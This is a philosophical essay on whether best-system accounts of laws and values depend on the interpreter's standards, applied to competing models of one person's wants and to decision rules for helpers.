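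Lewis later relied on ordinary psychology, which he thought people know implicitly, much as they know the grammar of their language. This makes charity depend less on the interpreter, who can be wrong about what ordinary psychology implies. But Lewis thought it implies little definite about unusual cases, and Joan Miller's comparison of Americans and Indians suggests that it varies across cultures. Williams relies on what people have reason to want, whatever any interpreter thinks. His interpreters would have to answer ethical questions before they could work out what Karl desires. Buchanan and Dogramaci note that Williams takes no position on whether it is irrational to want a saucer of mud.

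Ana's friend, who thinks everyone should exercise, may find Model B more charitable because in that model Ana wants what the friend thinks she should want. A flatmate who thinks she works too hard and needs her evenings may prefer Model D for the same reason. On Williams's view, one of them may be right, but they would have to work out what is good for Ana to know which, because how she spends her evenings fits both models.

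## Whether value as a best system can be independent of the observer's standards

Ana's friend and her flatmate agree about how she spends her evenings but choose different models of her, because they judge models by different standards. Normally we would say that at least one of them must be wrong. But on the best-system account of value, Ana's values are whatever the best summary of the facts about her assigns to her, so each of them may be right by their own standards. We can state the objection as an argument:

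1. What Ana wants depends on which model of her is best.
2. Which model is best depends on the standards for judging models.
3. Those standards come from the people who interpret her.
4. So what Ana wants depends on the people who interpret her.

Lewis considered this argument as it applies to laws. In 1994 he called it the worst problem for his account, because when we ask where the standards come from, "the answer may seem to be that they come from us". Friend (2022), in *The Humean pragmatic turn and the case for revisionary best systems accounts*, describes Lewis's imagined "ratbag idealist", who thinks the laws depend on how we think. If they did, physicists could change the laws by coming to prefer longer equations, which would be absurd.

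Lewis worried less about beliefs and desires than about laws of nature, and Schwarz suggests a reason. If creatures with a different psychology denied that Karl believes snow is white, we could reasonably say that they meant something else by "believes". It is less clear that creatures with a different idea of simplicity would mean something else by "law of nature". But this doesn't help with Ana, because her friend and her flatmate mean the same thing by "wants" and still disagree about whether to book a class.

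Bialek, in *Relative and Objective, on Balance*, defends Lewis's account against the charge that it is not objective enough. Bialek separates two versions of the charge, that laws would depend on minds and that they would be relative to standards. Something can be relative without depending on anyone's mind. For example, a parcel may be too large under one country's postal rules and not under another's, whatever anyone thinks. Conversely, the number of people now in pain depends on minds but is not relative to anything. Ana's wants depend on her own mind, but the objection to the best-system account of value is that it would make them vary with other people's standards too.

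Most replies to the objection come from writers on laws, so applying them to a person's wants goes beyond what those writers have defended.

### If nature is kind

Lewis replied that the standards might make no difference, because the world might happen to put one system so far ahead of its rivals that it wins under any reasonable standards. He added that the standards are only partly up to us. The rate at which we trade one kind of simplicity for another may depend on our psychology, but a straight line is simpler than a curve described by a fourth-degree equation, however we think.

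Sider holds that the laws of nature are objective if all the relevant standards select the same ones. The relevant standards don't include one that ranks a list of every event highest but is otherwise normal, or one that belongs to people who use "law of nature" to mean a joke. Sider allows that there may be no objective fact about which standards are relevant.

This reply is reasonable for physics, where a few equations summarise a huge number of facts, but nobody has compared the candidate systems to see whether one is clearly best. Pruss (2023), in *On the plurality of bestnesses*, sees little reason to expect all the standards to agree, and adds that if they did, this would be true only of our world.

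To apply the reply to a person, we can turn it into a test:

1. Choose a decision, such as whether the friend should book Ana another class.
2. List the weights on description length, the description languages and the assumptions about planners that reasonable people might use.
3. For each combination, find the model with the lowest total cost.
4. Work out what a helper should do if that model is right.
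5. Call the decision robust if no two combinations lead to different acts.

The test compares acts because two models can disagree about a person and still give a helper the same reason to act.

The friend should book a class if Model B is right but not if Model D is right. Under Model A, bookings have no effect on her, so the friend has no reason to make them. Model C, the bare list, contains no wants, so it gives the friend no guidance. The table uses the description lengths from earlier sections, a record of twenty evenings and no restriction on planners. As before, w is the weight on description length.

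| Basic words in the language | w = 0.2 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first assumed | C: no guidance | B and D tie: no answer | A: don't book |
| "Temptation" | B: book | B: book | B: book |
| "Keeping a booking" | D: don't book | D: don't book | D: don't book |
| Neither | C: no guidance | C: no guidance | A: don't book |

Three of the twelve combinations favour booking, five count against it and four don't settle the matter, so the decision is not robust. After 200 evenings with the same pattern, the three columns are identical, so the weight on simplicity no longer matters. The choice of language still matters, because Model B wins with "temptation", Model D wins with "keeping a booking", and the two tie in the other languages.

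The assumption about planners can make the result look better than it is. If the observer considers only Boltzmann-rational planners, Model B is excluded. For the original twenty evenings, eight combinations then count against booking and four are inconclusive. None favours booking, so the decision passes the test, but only because the observer excluded the opposing model beforehand.

Other decisions about Ana do pass. If the friend both sold her television and cancelled her gym membership, Ana would be worse off under every model that gives her any wants. Lewis's reply therefore works for some questions about a person but fails for others, including the one the friend needs to answer.

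### When a tie matters

Physicists can often tolerate a tie for best system. Callender (2023), in *Humean Laws of Nature*, observes that scientists don't worry much about choosing between Schrödinger's wave mechanics and Heisenberg's matrix mechanics, two formulations of quantum theory. Under Lewis's rule, only what the tied systems share counts as law, but a physicist loses little by this if the systems make the same predictions.

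Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that preferences are different because two preference models can make the same predictions but lead to vastly different results if an AI maximises the preferences in them. Models B and D differ on what Ana wants, which is what the friend needs to know.

A commenter on the post describes a case in physics where the choice between two theories can matter even though they predict the same observations. Someone who cared about the invisible angels in Armstrong's rival to general relativity might act differently depending on whether they believed the angels existed. Such cases are unusual in physics but normal for preference models, because a helper uses the model to find out what to promote.

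This difference makes the objection more serious for value than for laws. An arbitrary choice between Models B and D determines how Ana spends her evenings, while one between two formulations of quantum theory may affect only how a physicist calculates.

### Fixing the standards by name

Another reply tries to remove the dependence on us by specifying the standards once and for all. Suppose we define the laws as the best system by the standards that physics departments on Earth use in 2025. Sider points out that there would then have been no laws if there had been no physics departments. We can avoid this by using the description only to pick out the standards, which we then name M. The best system by M would be the same even if nobody had ever existed.

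Lewis once thought this solved the problem but later decided that it "only makes it harder to state". Sider's explanation is that naming makes the laws independent of minds without making them objective. Suppose different groups in Brooklyn use "cool song" for different properties of sound, each reflecting that group's taste. Whether a song has one of these properties does not depend on anyone's opinion, but no group has a better claim to the phrase than the others. The same would be true of communities that used different standards for "law".

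The same problem arises for Ana. The friend and the flatmate could name different standards, with Model B best by the friend's and Model D best by the flatmate's. Each could then make a claim about Ana's wants that would not depend on anyone's opinion, but neither claim would settle whether to book a class.

Sider is more sympathetic to a related proposal, which lists the properties that laws must systematise, such as mass, charge, spin and distances in space and time. He prefers Lewis's original theory, but would choose this one if he had to do without natural properties. The main objection is that a list seems to explain nothing. We can't explain why everyone at a party was a philosopher by listing all the parties that only philosophers attended and saying that this was one of them. But Sider allows that a list may be justified if the same items also appear in explanations of many other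 things, such as causation and the contents of thoughts.

Someone could defend a list of basic human wants in a similar way. Food, rest, health and company appear in explanations of what people buy, whom they live with and what they regret. Such a list would exclude a basic desire for a saucer of mud, but it would probably include rest and health, so it would allow both Model B and Model D.

### Making the answer relative

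We could instead accept the conclusion of the argument and say that there are no laws or wants except relative to a set of standards. The earlier proposal to relativise laws to a vocabulary does this for one of the standards. Pruss argues that even a perfectly natural vocabulary would leave many choices open:

- **Informativeness.** We might measure this by the share of possible states that a theory rules out. But a law saying that two kinds of mass are always equal leaves a set of states with zero volume, and mathematicians have many ways of comparing such sets.
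- **Brevity.** The length of a theory depends on whether we write it with brackets or in another notation, and on which logical operations we treat as basic.
- **Balance.** There are many ways of combining the two measures, especially if informativeness is not a single number.

Each reasonable measure has its own concept of law and may provide a different way of giving scientific explanations. Pruss finds this complicated and not objective enough. Lewis's account was attractive partly because it needed only a pattern of particular facts, but it now needs a large family of concepts to say what a law is.

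Sider objects that if laws were relative to a set of properties, almost everything we say would be too. What would have happened in other circumstances depends on the laws, and causation depends on one or both of these. Many ordinary concepts, including action and even chair, depend on causation. A relativist could reply that our situation picks out a local standard. But the standard can't be whatever physicists use, because physicists make mistakes. If it is whatever would be most useful to us, we have to explain usefulness, which seems to involve causation, and so we are relying on laws again.

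Similarly, if wants are relative to standards, so are the judgements that depend on them. Whether the friend has helped Ana or imposed on her depends on what she wants, and whether a gift was thoughtful or someone acted against her will may depend on it too. A court that has to decide whether someone acted against Ana's will could not accept "relative to some standards" as an answer.

How bad this is depends on how far it goes. Sider accepts that many concepts are vague around the edges, as long as ordinary judgements come out the same on every reasonable way of making them precise. We probably already think of wants this way, since few people would insist on an exact fact about whether Ana prefers one comedy to another. Bialek similarly thinks that laws can be relative within limits, and that scientific practice should determine both the relativity and the limits. But interpreting people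 belongs to several practices at once. A therapist may assume that people often act against what they want, while an economist who uses revealed preference assumes that they don't. The two would set different limits, and Ana's evenings would be within one set but outside the other.

### Choosing standards for their usefulness

The philosopher Ned Hall accepts that the standards reflect human needs and argues that this is an advantage. As Dorst reports the argument in *Toward a Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature*, if laws forced events to happen, it would be obvious why physicists care about them. But if laws are only patterns in events, physicists need another reason to care about them, and the best candidate is that laws are useful to know.

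Dorst illustrates what makes information useful with a maze. A stranger offers to sell you one of four kinds of information at the same price:

- the total number of left and right turns you must take
- directions that depend on what is happening on the far side of the maze
- directions that depend on your distance from the centre
- directions that depend on your immediate surroundings

Someone looking down at the maze might find any of these interesting, but someone inside can use only the last. Dorst argues that Lewis's standards suit the person looking down. He would replace them with standards favouring principles that creatures like us can use to make predictions.

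Callender compares this change with one in ethics. *Ideal Observer* theories hold that ethical statements describe the attitudes of an imaginary observer who knows everything, is perfectly consistent and has no bias or passion. Lewis's account is similar because it treats the laws as whatever an observer who knew every fact would choose by the standards of science. The observer's remoteness from us is a problem for both kinds of theory. Lewis's observer might choose laws that we could never use, just as an observer without passions might approve of things we don't care about.

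In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed an *Ideal Advisor*, a fully informed version of you who considers what would be best for you as you are, with your limitations. According to Callender, philosophers of science have taken the same approach. Siegfried Jaag and Christian Loew, for example, require standards that make laws as cognitively useful as possible to creatures like us. Such laws work for small parts of the universe and tolerate small errors of measurement, so an engineer who is slightly wrong about the weight of a Mars rover will not send it far off course.

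Railton's theory already concerns what is good for an individual, so the comparison closely fits particular people's wants, although Callender does not apply it to them. An ideal observer who had Ana's wants but no weaknesses would not need a booking. An ideal advisor would know that the actual Ana gives in to television, and would tell her to book. But that advice assumes Model B. If Model D is right, the advisor would tell her to enjoy her evening in. The advisor starts from what Ana wants, so we can't use the recommendation to find out what she wants.

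Callender also mentions Richard Brandt's 1955 objection that two people might meet the definition of an ideal observer and still react in opposite ways to the same act, because they had different desires or upbringings. Callender thinks this problem becomes more pressing as standards become more practical, since the best advice depends on who receives it.

Friend agrees with Hall that the usefulness of simplicity and strength counts in favour of Lewis's account, but opposes adding further practical standards. Supporters of adding them cite cases such as the planets. If the axioms of Newton's theory include the initial state of the solar system, it follows that all the planets orbit in the same direction. This then seems to count as a law, although it is not one. One proposed remedy is to require laws to apply to a wide range of starting conditions. Friend argues that Lewis's account has reasonable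 answers to such cases. He also thinks that the new standards reverse the order of explanation. In his view, simplicity and strength explain why laws are useful when they are, so these further kinds of usefulness are not part of what makes something a law.

*From Nomic Humeanism to Normative Relativism* (Gómez Sánchez, 2023) questions Hall's starting point. It argues that the usual explanation of why laws are especially valuable to us relies on a principle that conflicts with our best account of practical rationality.

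Friend's criticism seems even stronger when we apply it to wants. If Ana wanted something easy to arrange, that would be convenient for her friend, but the convenience doesn't make her more likely to want it. If ease of use were one of the standards, people would tend to want whatever others could most easily provide.

The interpreters may also have different purposes. Physicists mostly agree that laws should help them predict and explain. But a gym wants to sell classes, a television company wants viewers and a friend wants to help. The most useful summary for the gym might include only the fact that bookings bring Ana in, and not whether she is glad to be there. If the interpreter's purposes set the standards, Ana's values will vary with who is interested in her, which was the objection. We can't easily avoid this by allowing only the purpose of helping her, because helping her largely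 means giving her what she wants, and we need the standards to work out what that is.

Callender ends by suggesting that laws are like negotiated settlements. He draws on a reading of David Hume, who noticed that people's moral feelings vary with their position and thought that they need a shared point of view to talk to one another at all. On this view, scientists settle their differences by experiment where they can, and otherwise by standards such as simplicity. People could similarly settle on standards for interpreting one another. But neither party to a negotiation about what Ana wants should be able to overrule her, so we might look to her for the standards.

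### Using the person's own standards

If Ana's own standards determine which model of her is best, her values no longer depend on anyone else's standards. *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) gives some idea of what her standards might be, though it is about how the values of people and AI systems become more coherent, not how an observer should interpret those values.

*Value systematisation* is the process of coming to treat one's existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, someone who objects to many particular ways of harming nature may come to think of herself as an environmentalist. According to Ngo, people balance simplicity against *conservatism*, the wish to keep the values they already have. Utilitarians, who care mainly about maximising welfare, give simplicity a lot of weight and accept some conclusions that most people resist. In other areas, such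 as taste in food, few people feel a need to systematise.

Ngo also says that simplicity depends on the concepts a person already uses to understand the world. For example, "doing what God wants" is a strange thing to value for someone who doesn't believe in any gods. So Ana's concepts could supply the description language, and her willingness to give up old values for simpler ones could determine the balance between simplicity and strength.

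Systematising a person's values can change them as well as summarise them. Suppose Ana dislikes wasting bookings, finishes dull books and eats leftovers she doesn't enjoy. She decides that she cares about not wasting things. She may then start to feel that an unused gym membership is a waste, and go to the gym on evenings without a booking, when she used to watch television. Her new principle was a good summary of her old habits, but it has given her a reason to act that she didn't have before. We would have to say whether the standards should describe Ana before or after she adopted the principle.

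A critic commenting on Ngo's post asks why anyone would replace several values with one simpler value that generates them, since the person cares about the original values and not the generator. Ngo replies that the original values often don't clearly determine what to do when they conflict, so a person may have reason to revise them. This is plausible, but it means Ana's existing values may be partly unsettled. If they are, an observer has no complete set to discover.

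The more basic problem is circularity. Ngo calls simplicity and conservatism *meta-values*, and an observer has to infer these from Ana's behaviour like any other value. This inference needs standards. If the observer uses their own, Ana's values depend on the observer again. If the observer uses Ana's, they must already know the standards they are trying to infer.

We could look for standards that support themselves. Let s be a set of standards, and let f(s) be the standards that Ana accepts according to the model that wins under s. We then require

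s = f(s).

Suppose Ana sometimes says she was weak to stay in. An observer whose language has a basic word for temptation selects Model B, takes the remark as sincere and concludes that Ana thinks in terms of temptation. An observer whose language has a basic word for keeping a booking selects Model D, takes the remark as politeness towards a friend who likes the gym and concludes that Ana thinks in terms of not wasting bookings. Both languages satisfy the equation. When w = 1, an observer whose language has neither word selects Model C. That model gives Ana no standards, so this language does not satisfy the equation. Requiring the equation to hold therefore rules out some standards, but does not decide between Models B and D.

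### Finding wants where there are none

Even if everyone agreed on the standards of simplicity, strength and balance, the account could still find values in something that had none. In *Best Systems in Lawless Worlds*, Ulrich Meyer raises a parallel objection to Lewis's account of laws.

Meyer defines a lawless world as one where, if some properties had been different, no others would have differed as a result. Everything there happens by accident, but accidents can form patterns. Suppose a few things in a lawless world have property F, and all of them happen to have property G. The statement "All Fs are Gs" shortens the description of that world, and nothing else explains the pattern, so the best system includes the statement as a law.

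Lewis's supporters could count a regularity as a law only if it covers enough facts. But then a world with only two Fs, both of them G, could not have a law about Fs, although physicists often study imaginary worlds that contain just two masses or a single atom. If they set the threshold relative to the size of the world, adding many unrelated objects could turn a law into an accident. Meyer concludes that the account either finds laws in lawless worlds or misses laws with very few instances.

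Nobody seems to have published the corresponding objection about agents without preferences, but we can construct one. Imagine someone who cares about neither television nor the gym and tosses a fair coin every evening to choose between them. A list of twenty evenings takes 20 bits. A model of the same form as Model A, which gives this person a preference and some noise, takes 5 bits plus the bits needed to encode the evenings. If the coin gives the same result 16 times, the total is 19.44 bits, so this model beats the list at w = 1. About 1 in 85 such people will get the same result at least 16 times, and the best-system account would assign them a preference they don't have.

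If the facts include dispositions as well as actual behaviour, a defender can answer that the coin was always equally likely to land the other way, so the best summary of that disposition contains no preference. Lewis's supporters cannot easily give the same answer about laws, because on most views the laws help determine what would have happened.

A thermostat reliably turns the heating on when a room falls below 20 degrees, but this disposition doesn't settle whether it has wants. We could describe the thermostat by that rule or by saying that it wants the room to be warmer. The rule is probably shorter in a language without a basic word for wanting, but the description with a want could be shorter in a language that has one. The choice of language may therefore determine whether a thermostat has wants.

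A threshold that required wants to explain a wide variety of behaviour would exclude the thermostat, but it might also exclude genuine wants that people rarely act on. A woman who lives far inland may long to see the sea and do nothing about it except once ask the price of a train ticket. If the threshold depends on how much else she does, then taking up chess could mean she no longer counts as wanting to see the sea. Counting what she is disposed to do, as well as what she does, would help, since she would go if someone offered to take her. But we would still have to decide how many such dispositions make a want.

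### Acting where the readings agree

A helper may not need to decide which standards are correct. The helper could keep every reading of Ana that some reasonable set of standards selects, and act only in ways that none of those readings counts against. Write V_R(a) for the value of act a to Ana under reading R, and a₀ for leaving things as they are. The helper may do a only if

V_R(a) ≥ V_R(a₀) for every reading R that remains.

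Suppose an evening is worth 1 to Ana if she spends it on the activity she would rather do, and 0 otherwise. The gym also offers bookings that she can cancel for free. Under Model D, she would cancel and watch television. Under Model B, we assume that such a booking would still get her to the gym half the time.

| Reading | No booking | Ordinary booking | Free cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B: wants the gym, gives in to television | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
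| Model D: likes television, dislikes waste | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the alternative is no booking, the friend may make a booking with free cancellation, because it helps Ana under Model B and leaves her no worse off under Model D. An ordinary booking is not allowed, because it leaves her worse off under Model D. The friend can therefore do something useful without settling what Ana wants.

The result depends on which option counts as the status quo. If the friend already makes ordinary bookings, switching to free cancellation would be worse for Ana under Model B, and stopping would be worse still. The rule would then require the friend to carry on, even though Model D is a reason against every booking.

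It also depends on which readings remain. On the reverse of Model B, Ana wants to watch television but feels obliged to attend any class that someone books for her. Suppose free cancellation gets her to the gym half the time on this reading too. A booking with free cancellation is then worth 0.5 to her and no booking is worth 1, so the friend may no longer make even that kind of booking. Charity does not clearly exclude this reading. If the helper also keeps the reverse of every reading, any change that helps Ana under one reading will harm her under another, so the rule will allow only changes that make no difference to her.

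The friend could allow some risk by giving each model a probability. Suppose only Models B and D remain, and let q be the probability of Model B. An ordinary booking has an expected value of q, no booking has 1 − q, and free cancellation has 1 − q/2. Free cancellation is best when q is between 0 and 2/3, and an ordinary booking is best above 2/3. The friend no longer needs to be certain which model is right, but q has to come from a prior, because Ana's evenings are equally probable under both models.
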